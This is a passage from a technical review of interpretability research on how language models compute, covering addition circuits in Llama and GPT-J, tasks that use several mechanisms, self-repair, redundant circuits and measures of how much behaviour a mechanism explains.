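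Nikankin and colleagues treat each operator as having its own circuit because they count roughly 45% of its important neurons as unique to it. Their overlap data suggest more sharing, with an average Jaccard index of 0.54 between two operators' neurons. If two sets of n neurons have s in common, then s / (2n − s) = 0.54, so s is about 0.70n. Two operators therefore share about 70% of their important neurons on average, and at most about 30% can be unique to one operator. The 45% figure seems to be the unshared portion of the two sets combined.

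### Numbers as positions on dials

A rule about last digits needs a representation in which 4, 14 and 24 have something in common, and Fourier features provide one. They work like a dial whose hand goes round once every T numbers, where T is the period. On a dial with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same position. A dial with a period of 2 distinguishes only odd from even. The model can store the position of a number a as cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

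To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on every dial. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | Remainder 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, same as 144° | Last digit 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The dial with a period of 100 would be enough if it were perfectly accurate, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. They are 36° apart on the dial for 10 and 180° apart on the dial for 2, so the shorter periods help rule out near misses.

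Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for these dials in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. They described each number with nine values: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods in the table. They call the resulting shape a helix because the linear part stretches the circles out.

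To test the helix in GPT-J, they took a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in a helical reconstruction of the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the full residual stream and 6.13 for a nine-dimensional reconstruction using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for compressing data. The helix is therefore a good description of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than PCA on three of five other tasks, including division by 5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

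Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in this identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

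They suspect that the MLPs use identities like this but could not isolate the calculation. Their evidence that the model represents the sum on dials is much stronger than their evidence about how it computes the sum. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

They also suggest that a model may use dials because adding along a simple number line is too inaccurate. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99 well, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers along that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for the model itself.

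### Adding months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so moving six places around it would have been the obvious method.

They first looked for the layer that combines the two inputs. For each task, they used training to look for a few directions in the residual stream that, when copied alone from another prompt, would change one part of the calculation. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with more than 90% success. Just after that MLP, they could reliably change only the result. The circle of months didn't appear at this token until layers 22 to 25, so the model probably doesn't use the circle to do the addition.

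They then patched between tasks. Copying these directions from "6 + 8 =" into any months prompt should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model normally gets such months questions right, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Copying from the August question into an addition prompt should produce 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with the name of a month, and two questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so the copied directions still represented an ordinary sum.

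This is better evidence than the results of the first search, because they had trained that search to find directions that produced the expected changes. They trained it on each task separately, so the training did not ensure that a sum from an addition prompt would work as a month.

The results for days of the week are less consistent. To predict the patching results, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that the model counts Monday as 5, but a different experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

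They also trained probes to read the dials on addition prompts, then used the probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the answers moved to the intended targets. But they had to make the features ten times as strong as usual, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers probably use other information as well.

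### What 28 neurons can and can't do

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP that write mostly in the directions that represent the sum. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. All but one of the neurons they found for the other tasks were among these 28. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with the same period.

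The table shows accuracy when the researchers kept only these neurons in the layer 18 MLP, set them to zero, or reversed the sign of their activations. For the first three tasks, it covers questions that move forward by at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
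| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to arithmetic, since removing all the others there harms performance much less. They also matter when the questions are worded differently. But the second column doesn't show that 28 neurons can add by themselves, because every other layer and all the attention heads were still active.

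Without the 28 neurons (third column), the model still gets 24% of sums and half of the questions about hours right, far above chance, so other layers must contribute to the sum or partly make up for the loss. The researchers probably also missed some neurons in layer 18. When they kept only the 28, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers, as we would expect if the missing neurons had long periods.

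Flipping the signs does more damage than removing the neurons because the flipped neurons push towards the wrong positions on the dials, whereas removed neurons contribute nothing.

Llama's MLPs also suggest how the model could do the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, since each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. On ordinary sums, though, both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, so the exact calculation remains unclear.

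### Rough size and last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, used attribution graphs to study addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. For a sum such as 36 + 59, a rough estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 leave 95 as the only possible answer.

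The path for the last digit uses features that work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. This looks closer to a bag of heuristics than to a clock, because the model would need a separate entry for each pair of digits instead of one operation for all of them. But the helper network that supplies an attribution graph's features favours features that are rarely active. It might therefore split a smooth periodic calculation into separate entries, making the method look more like a table than it is.

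### Whether the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation depends on the result n like this:

activation = cos(2π(n − 8) / 10)

The activation is highest when n ends in 8. Under the procedure that Nikankin and colleagues used, this neuron would be classified as a perfect match for the rule "the result ends in 8", because all its top prompts have such results. In the Fourier account, the same neuron is one of several that together set the position on the dial for 10. So the finding that 91% of neurons match a rule doesn't count against the Fourier account. The mod-10 features behind successor heads can also be interpreted in either of these two ways.

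Other rules are harder to translate. A neuron with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 should also peak at 65 and 265, so a single wave can't describe a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula can, because it adds several waves and a linear term. But the formula has 27 adjustable values for each neuron, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a single wave. When they replaced the real neuron values in GPT-J with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

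The two teams may also have described different stages of the calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied the point in layer 18 where the model combines the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues included every layer from 16 onwards, and their neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. By then, the model may already have the answer and only need to convert it into a token. Many of the "heuristics" could be part of this conversion, like the MLPs in GPT-J that turn the completed helix into an answer. It is uncertain whether this explains the example, because Feucht and colleagues didn't study subtraction.

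Researchers still disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of unrelated rules, any of which could be missing without changing how the others work, while Feucht and colleagues describe coordinated groups, in which the neurons for each period add up to one position on a dial.

### Predictions that could separate them

If the model had learned its rules only for written sums, we wouldn't expect its answers to questions about months to depend on them. The patching and ablation results are therefore strong evidence against rules specific to one task, but not against heuristics in general. Once the model has converted August into 8, rules about the result of 6 + 8 would work just as well as dials would. Transfer shows that the tasks share a module, but not what the module does internally.

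In Li and Subramani's earlier comparison of six tasks, addition had the clearest set of components of its own. But none of the other five tasks required the model to add, so these components would have looked specific to the addition task even if they transferred to many other tasks.

Llama 3.1 8B answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was higher. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 61%. If the model were moving around a circle of 12 months, starting from November should be as easy as starting from January. The errors fit a model that adds first and then has to convert a sum outside the normal range.

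GPT-J's mistakes are less decisive evidence. When it gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that the model was failing to carry. Its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the answer also score highly. The Clock account predicts these mistakes, but a slightly wrong estimate of size or too weak a rule about the range would also produce them.

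Removing individual groups of neurons should be more informative. Two of the 28 neurons in Llama have a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity. We would expect this if the neurons separate odd from even on a dial, but also if they implement a pair of rules about odd and even results.

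Neurons with longer periods would allow a clearer test. Suppose researchers removed a neuron that is most active for results ending in 8. If the neuron only implements a rule about 8, sums ending in 3 should be unaffected. If it follows a cosine wave, its activation is strongly negative for those sums, which helps move the model's answer away from 8. Removing it should then harm those sums too. Nikankin and colleagues compared prompts that fit a rule with all the prompts that don't, which would average out such an effect.

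Any answer may apply only to models that tokenize numbers in the same way as the models studied. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gives each digit its own token, so it must combine the digits before it can use a circular representation of the whole number. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such models, as do Kantamneni and Tegmark.

The 28 neurons are strong evidence for the second premise of the leverage argument because they do the same job for numbers and months, whatever happens inside the module. But they explain little about why the model gets some months questions wrong. Asked for the month twenty months after October, the model may correctly calculate 30 and then fail to convert it to June. On the months questions the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. Many of these errors must therefore arise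 in the conversion from number to month, which the researchers left for future work.

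## When one task turns out to use several mechanisms

Llama's 28 neurons contribute to several tasks that look different to a person. Models also sometimes use several mechanisms for prompts that a researcher counts as one task. Researchers looking for a circuit usually average each component's importance over all their prompts and report the components that score highest. This procedure returns a single circuit even if half the prompts depend on one mechanism and half on another.

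### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how easily averaging can hide a mixture. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one circuit for addition and one for entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Each circuit contained the most important 5% of the model's edges, which are the connections between components. They scored the circuits like this:

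faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component's output taken from a different prompt. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that reduce m.

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. A circuit found on an equal mixture of addition and binding tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, yet almost all its edges came from the separate addition and binding circuits. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on binding, while the binding circuit scored 0.60 on binding and 0.12 on addition.

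To check whether a single task uses several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants changed the wording, some added people or objects, and some replaced names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the test variant's own circuit by more than random variation between test prompts could explain.

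Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The table gives examples.

| Variants A and B | Model | On A: A's circuit / B's circuit | On B: B's circuit / A's circuit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that need two or four tokens of context | GPT-2 Small | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.89 | Both ways |
| Binding, asking about the first or eighth box | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 / 1.22 | 0.93 / 0.27 | One way |
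| Binding, asking about the first or eighth box | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.52 | Neither |
| IOI with names or with letters | GPT-2 Small | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 | Neither |

In Qwen, the circuit for the first box explains little of how the model answers questions about the eighth, but the circuit for the eighth works well on the first. One circuit may contain the other's mechanism and something more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

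These totals can make tasks look more fragmented than they are. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe one task. The test also counts small shortfalls as failures when scores vary little between prompts. Two of the five pairs failed in one direction, but their circuits transferred for practical purposes, since every circuit scored at least 0.90 on every variant the researchers tried it on.

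Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples first and then finding a circuit for each group. They list the edges that matter most for each example. An algorithm then compresses each list to 20 numbers and groups examples with similar numbers, without using information about which task or variant they came from.

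The method separated different tasks completely. It also did well on the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction. All the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the binding examples in these pairs fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups showed some division of this kind for two pairs.

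For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, because its own estimate produced too many groups when the examples came from a single task. Someone with a new dataset wouldn't know that number. Prompts with letters and prompts with names also differ in wording, so the method could separate them by how the model reads them, even if the model then solves both in the same way. The groups are best treated as hypotheses, which is how Rai and colleagues describe them.

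### Heads shared between two ways of asking

Other evidence suggests that a model processes different prompts for the same task in similar ways. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B and found heads that promote words describing the task. One head promotes words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital, with either kind of prompt, and words like "companies" when it has to name a product's maker.

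The researchers called these lexical task heads. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical heads were common to both prompting styles. The definition of a lexical head is lenient, since a head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten most promoted tokens is on a list of words for the task. The 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly.

A patching experiment is better evidence that the heads have the same function whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. The researchers recorded the heads' average outputs in one prompt style and inserted a scaled-up version into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. The same heads' outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect.

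How active these heads are may help explain why wording affects accuracy. They were more active in prompts the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of its mistakes. Misleading examples can also activate heads for the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answers "America" instead of "Dodge", because the second example could show either a product's maker or its country.

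The 73% figure can be partly reconciled with the failed transfers. A Jaccard index of 0.55, the median for one-way pairs, means that two circuits of equal size share 71% of their edges. Heads and edges are different units, but in each study most of the parts recur. The transfer test shows that the remaining parts are often necessary too.

A shared head can also be very active for one wording and only weakly active for another. It might then rank in the top 5% only for the first, so the circuits would differ even though the head contributes to both. The lexical heads are only part of the mechanism. Patching them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues also cite Guy Davidson and colleagues, who found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different function-vector heads.

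### Many local rules in OthelloGPT

A model can also use many mechanisms on every input. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on random Othello games to predict legal moves. Its input is only the list of moves so far, but a probe can read the state of the board from its residual stream. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a project supervised by Neel Nanda, investigated how the model computes the board state and the legal moves.

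The report describes many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player moves at A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, those squares and the one after them probably belong to that player. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct it. The report also describes 610 neurons that each detect one or more arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75% of the game's 1,036 arrangements of this kind.

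Removing one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. This suggests that other components support the same move, but the effect would also be weak if the neuron mattered little.

The report's evidence does not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. One commenter on the report argued that such an algorithm can look like a collection of separate rules. A program that loops over every square has a short description, but if all its checks run in parallel, an observer sees only many separate local tests. The question is then whether a short description could generate the list of rules. A later project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defined rules with one template, which specifies a square, a direction and the number of pieces to flip. If the model's own rules follow that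 template, the term "bag of heuristics" understates how organized they are.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features. This doesn't show that the models share a mechanism, because models can compute the same board state in different ways.

### Why ablation understates importance

Self-repair can make an ablated component look less important than it was. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It compared two measures of a layer's importance, the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

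For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. The drop should have been at least that large, because later layers also lose input they might need. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer made up part of the loss, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* expresses the compensation for a single head as:

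self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalization. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows, without another component having to replace the head's function.

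The amount of repair varies widely from token to token and is sometimes larger than the original effect. Some of the repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output, and different neurons do this on different prompts. A researcher therefore can't identify a head's backup once and remove it along with the head.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been ablated. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the strength of the correction depended on that of the previous layer's output. Suppose a layer writes 10 units in some direction and the next layer removes 3. Ablating the first layer also eliminates the correction, so the measured effect is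 7 units. This can't account for all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where backup heads and copy suppression make up for missing name movers.

### Different circuits for the same prompts

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model contains many circuits for the same task, all active at once. They searched GPT-2 Small for a set of edges that could do IOI with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, though this is more than the 46 or so expected by chance.

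The same approach produced pairs of accurate circuits with 4% to 11% overlap on all nine benchmarks. Other search methods were unstable too. One returned different IOI circuits depending on the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, although that order makes no difference to the model.

This is good evidence that a task can have more than one working circuit, but weaker evidence that the full model runs many separate mechanisms. If it did, the second circuit should still do the task after the first is removed, since 1,193 of the second circuit's edges would remain. But with the first circuit's edges removed, accuracy was 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the few shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

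The shared edges seem to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues found 20 IOI circuits with 11 edges in common, whereas random sets of edges of the same size would share none. Those 11 edges alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a path from the input through the first MLP and L10H7, the copy suppression head, to the output.

In the full model, L10H7 works against the right answer in IOI. It probably succeeds in isolation because nothing feeds its queries or keys, so it attends equally to every word and suppresses each one. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more. This is a real way to solve IOI with GPT-2's weights, but the head doesn't work this way when the whole model is running.

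Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable, because separate searches on prompts that name Mary first and prompts that name John first found accurate circuits without them. On the combined prompts, no circuit found without the edges exceeded 80% accuracy. However, when the order is fixed, the correct name is always in the same position, so a circuit could select it by position without detecting which name repeats.

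Stricter requirements make circuits more alike. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. Much of the variety therefore comes from weak requirements, though circuits that meet the stricter one can still differ substantially.

### Consequences for both kinds of target

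When a model has redundant mechanisms, a behaviour-specific circuit may be able to produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't produce it that way. The circuit's output accuracy therefore can't establish how the model produces the behaviour. A better test would compare the circuit's internal activity with the full model's. The three-edge IOI circuit would fail this test because L10H7 normally attends much more to "Mary" than to the first "John".

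Redundancy is just as much of a problem for the leverage argument. A part can do the same job in many tasks without any of those tasks depending on it, as when Llama copies English words using either token or concept induction heads. Explaining one kind of head would then explain only one way the model copies these words, and disabling it would leave the behaviour in place. Ablation could also underestimate a general part's importance if other parts can do its job. To find out how much depends on it, researchers would have to disable those alternatives too, which requires knowing what they are.

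## How much of a model's behaviour one mechanism explains

Supporters of the leverage argument claim that a few general parts explain a lot of behaviour, so they have to say how much. Researchers have published percentages, such as 77% for one attention head and 10% of prompts for a collection of neuron groups, but these are shares of very different totals. The same mechanism can look dominant or negligible depending on which total is used.

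### Four measures of coverage

Suppose a mechanism acts on 20 of every 1,000 tokens and lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 0.5 nats, so it lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats. The model's average loss is 3 nats, and the attention head that contains the mechanism lowers it by 0.0125 nats in total. These numbers are invented, but researchers do use these four measures.

| Measure | Divided by | Result | What it leaves out |
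|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss after ablation | The model's loss | 0.3% | Other parts that make up for the removal |
| Share of a component's effect | The effect of the whole component | 80% | How much the component matters |
| Faithfulness on one task | The model's performance on chosen prompts | Perhaps 95% | How often such prompts occur |
| Share of prompts covered | All prompts in a sample | 2% | How much of each prediction the mechanism explains |

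All four results are correct, but someone who reads only the second or third might think the mechanism explains most of what the model does.

### Copy suppression measured in loss

McDougall and colleagues attributed 76.9% of the direct effect of attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small to copy suppression. They also measured how much the head matters to the model as a whole. Replacing the head's direct effect on the output with its average raised the model's loss on web text by 0.0102 nats per token, or about 0.34% of the original loss of about 3.03. Replacing its indirect effects, which pass through later components, raised the loss by 0.0016.

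The 76.9% figure is a share of KL divergence, so we can't multiply it by the change in loss. The equivalent share of the net change in loss is 82%, which gives 0.82 × 0.0102 = 0.0084 nats, or 0.28% of the model's loss. Without copy suppression in this head, the correct token would be about 0.8% less probable on average.

It might make more sense to compare the head's contribution with what the model has learned, since the 3.03 nats are the loss that remains after training. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, about 7.8 more than the model's. Copy suppression in L10H7 accounts for 0.11% of that difference. The head has only about 0.16% of GPT-2 Small's parameters, though, so its contribution isn't small for its size.

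The head's benefit is also concentrated in a few tokens, which an average doesn't show. Half of the benefit comes from 5% of tokens, so the head must lower the loss on those tokens by at least 0.1 nats on average, which makes the correct token more than 10% more probable.

A small net effect can also come from large effects that cancel out. If a head lowers the loss by 0.10 on half of all tokens and raises it by 0.08 on the other half, its net benefit is only 0.01 per token, although the average size of its effect is 0.09. L10H7's effects partly cancel in this way. This isn't unusual, since most heads in the last three layers make predictions worse on more than a quarter of tokens.

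L10H7 looks much more important for calibration. GPT-2 Small is slightly overconfident, and removing the head's direct effect was enough to make it underconfident. A researcher trying to explain the model's calibration would have good reason to start with this head, even though it accounts for about a third of one percent of the loss.

### Why the shares don't add up

Components affect each other, so the results of measuring each one this way won't reliably add up to 100%.

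The attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 both suppress copies. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 suppresses more, because L10H7 has not already suppressed the word. In McDougall and colleagues' measurements of L10H7's indirect effects, the loss rose by 0.0016 when they cut every path from L10H7 to later components, but by only half as much when they left the path to L11H10 intact. Removing either head alone therefore understates their combined effect.

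Components that depend on each other cause the opposite error. An induction head can't find its match without the mark from a previous-token head, so removing either one can eliminate the whole effect, and each gets full credit. If Δ is the rise in loss after an ablation, the interaction between components A and B is:

interaction = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose removing two mechanisms together raises the loss by 0.05. If each partly compensates when the other is removed, removing either one alone might raise the loss by only 0.01, so each appears to explain 20% and the shares add up to 40%. If each works only when the other is present, removing either one raises the loss by the full 0.05, and the shares add up to 200%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found compensation on ordinary text too, so this problem isn't limited to special tasks such as indirect object identification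 (IOI).

### Causal scrubbing of the induction hypothesis

In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to measure how good an explanation of a model's behaviour is by testing everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. An explanation implies that some activations could come from a different text without changing the behaviour. The researcher replaces those activations with ones from another text and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

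In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they tested the standard account of induction in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They used only predictions that followed certain tokens, after which induction tends to help. On these, the model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads received their input from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it recovers:

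loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / (0.213 − 0.160)

In the standard account, the induction head's query comes from the current token, its key comes from the previous-token head, and the value it copies comes from the token it attends to. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
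| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns that ignore the current text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also let four first-layer heads work normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but approximate three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

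The textbook description of induction recovered only about a third of the induction heads' effect, even in a tiny model and on favourable tokens. The researchers had asked some of the people who worked on the original induction-heads paper to predict the result, and their guesses were roughly right. The heads were still doing induction, but they drew on more information than the description included, such as whether several recent tokens matched instead of just one.

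A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. A hypothesis that lets every part of the model work normally would score 100% but explain nothing. The researchers preferred the hypothesis in the last row to the one above it, despite its lower score, because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do.

The table also shows how errors combine. Under the standard account, the three claims lose 49, 21 and 10 points when tested separately, a total of 80, but only 65 when tested together. The combined score of 0.35 is close to the product of the separate scores, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. In every row, the combined score is within about two points of the product of the separate ones, as we would expect if each inaccuracy weakens whatever signal the others leave.

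All these percentages are shares of 0.053 nats on selected tokens. They measure how well a description fits two heads where those heads are useful, and provide almost no information about how much of the model's behaviour is explained by induction.

### How far n-gram rules go

Another line of work ignored the inside of the model and asked how often simple statistics could reproduce its predictions. An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed similar text in the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that keep some of the last few tokens, drop others and treat others as wildcards. If α is the resulting pattern, the rule's prediction for token t is:

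R(t) = (number of times t follows α) / (number of times any token follows α)

In one children's story, a small transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to". The closest rule, which matches a full stop followed by any token and then "loved to", also predicted "play".

Nguyen compared each prediction by a model with 160 million parameters against 378 rules that used up to seven tokens of context, and picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's. On a dataset of simple stories, the rule and the model had the same top token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. With a larger model on Wikipedia text, they had the same top token 68% of the time.

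Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer, so these results don't show that n-grams explain most of what the models do. A fixed procedure that always uses the longest recent passage of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training data agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Reaching 78% depends on choosing the right rule. Nguyen did not explain how a model would do that, so he calls the rules a description rather than an explanation.

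The fit also gets worse as models improve. During training, Nguyen's model first became more similar to the simplest rules and then less similar, while its similarity to the longest rules kept growing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study that found a similar progression in a version of GPT-2. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia models with a 5-gram model built from Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

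N-gram rules, which are based on counting phrases, are still a useful baseline. An account of a small model's internals that predicts the model's top token 60% of the time on simple text is hardly better than these rules.

### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

The largest attempt to measure coverage so far is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The team searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of MLP neurons that work together on many prompts. They didn't choose tasks in advance, so their results should depend less on what researchers already find interesting.

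They began with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to bring out particular behaviours. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron affected the model's top prediction ŷ at the last token:

score = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to h. They kept the top five neurons in each layer. As a check, they scored layer 18 on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 neurons included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found.

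Shilov and colleagues then built a co-occurrence graph, which links two neurons if both are often important on the same prompts. Neurons that are important on many prompts will overlap by chance, so they kept only links where the overlap was at least eight standard deviations above chance. For example, if two neurons each matter on 1% of ten million prompts, about 1,000 prompts should involve both by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,500 would be about 16 standard deviations too high, so the link would be kept.

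The researchers used an algorithm to divide this graph into groups, or communities, of up to 128 neurons. They ran it at six levels of detail and combined the results, because no single setting suited every mechanism. They treated 17 neurons separately because these were important on more than 20% of prompts.

Finally, they ran three causal tests on about nine million new prompts. Each test removes neurons at the last token, in some or all of the layers the group spans, and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The last column shows the results for a group that acts after the word "an".

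| Test | Neurons removed in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass | Median for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-important neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-important neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

If a model was certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.7 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 would mean about 82%. The second test rules out layers that the prediction didn't need, where any group would look sufficient. A group that only just passes can still leave out a good deal of what the layers contributed. If removing the layers causes a divergence of 0.7 and keeping the group leaves 0.2, the group has restored about 71% of that contribution.

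### What the "an" group does

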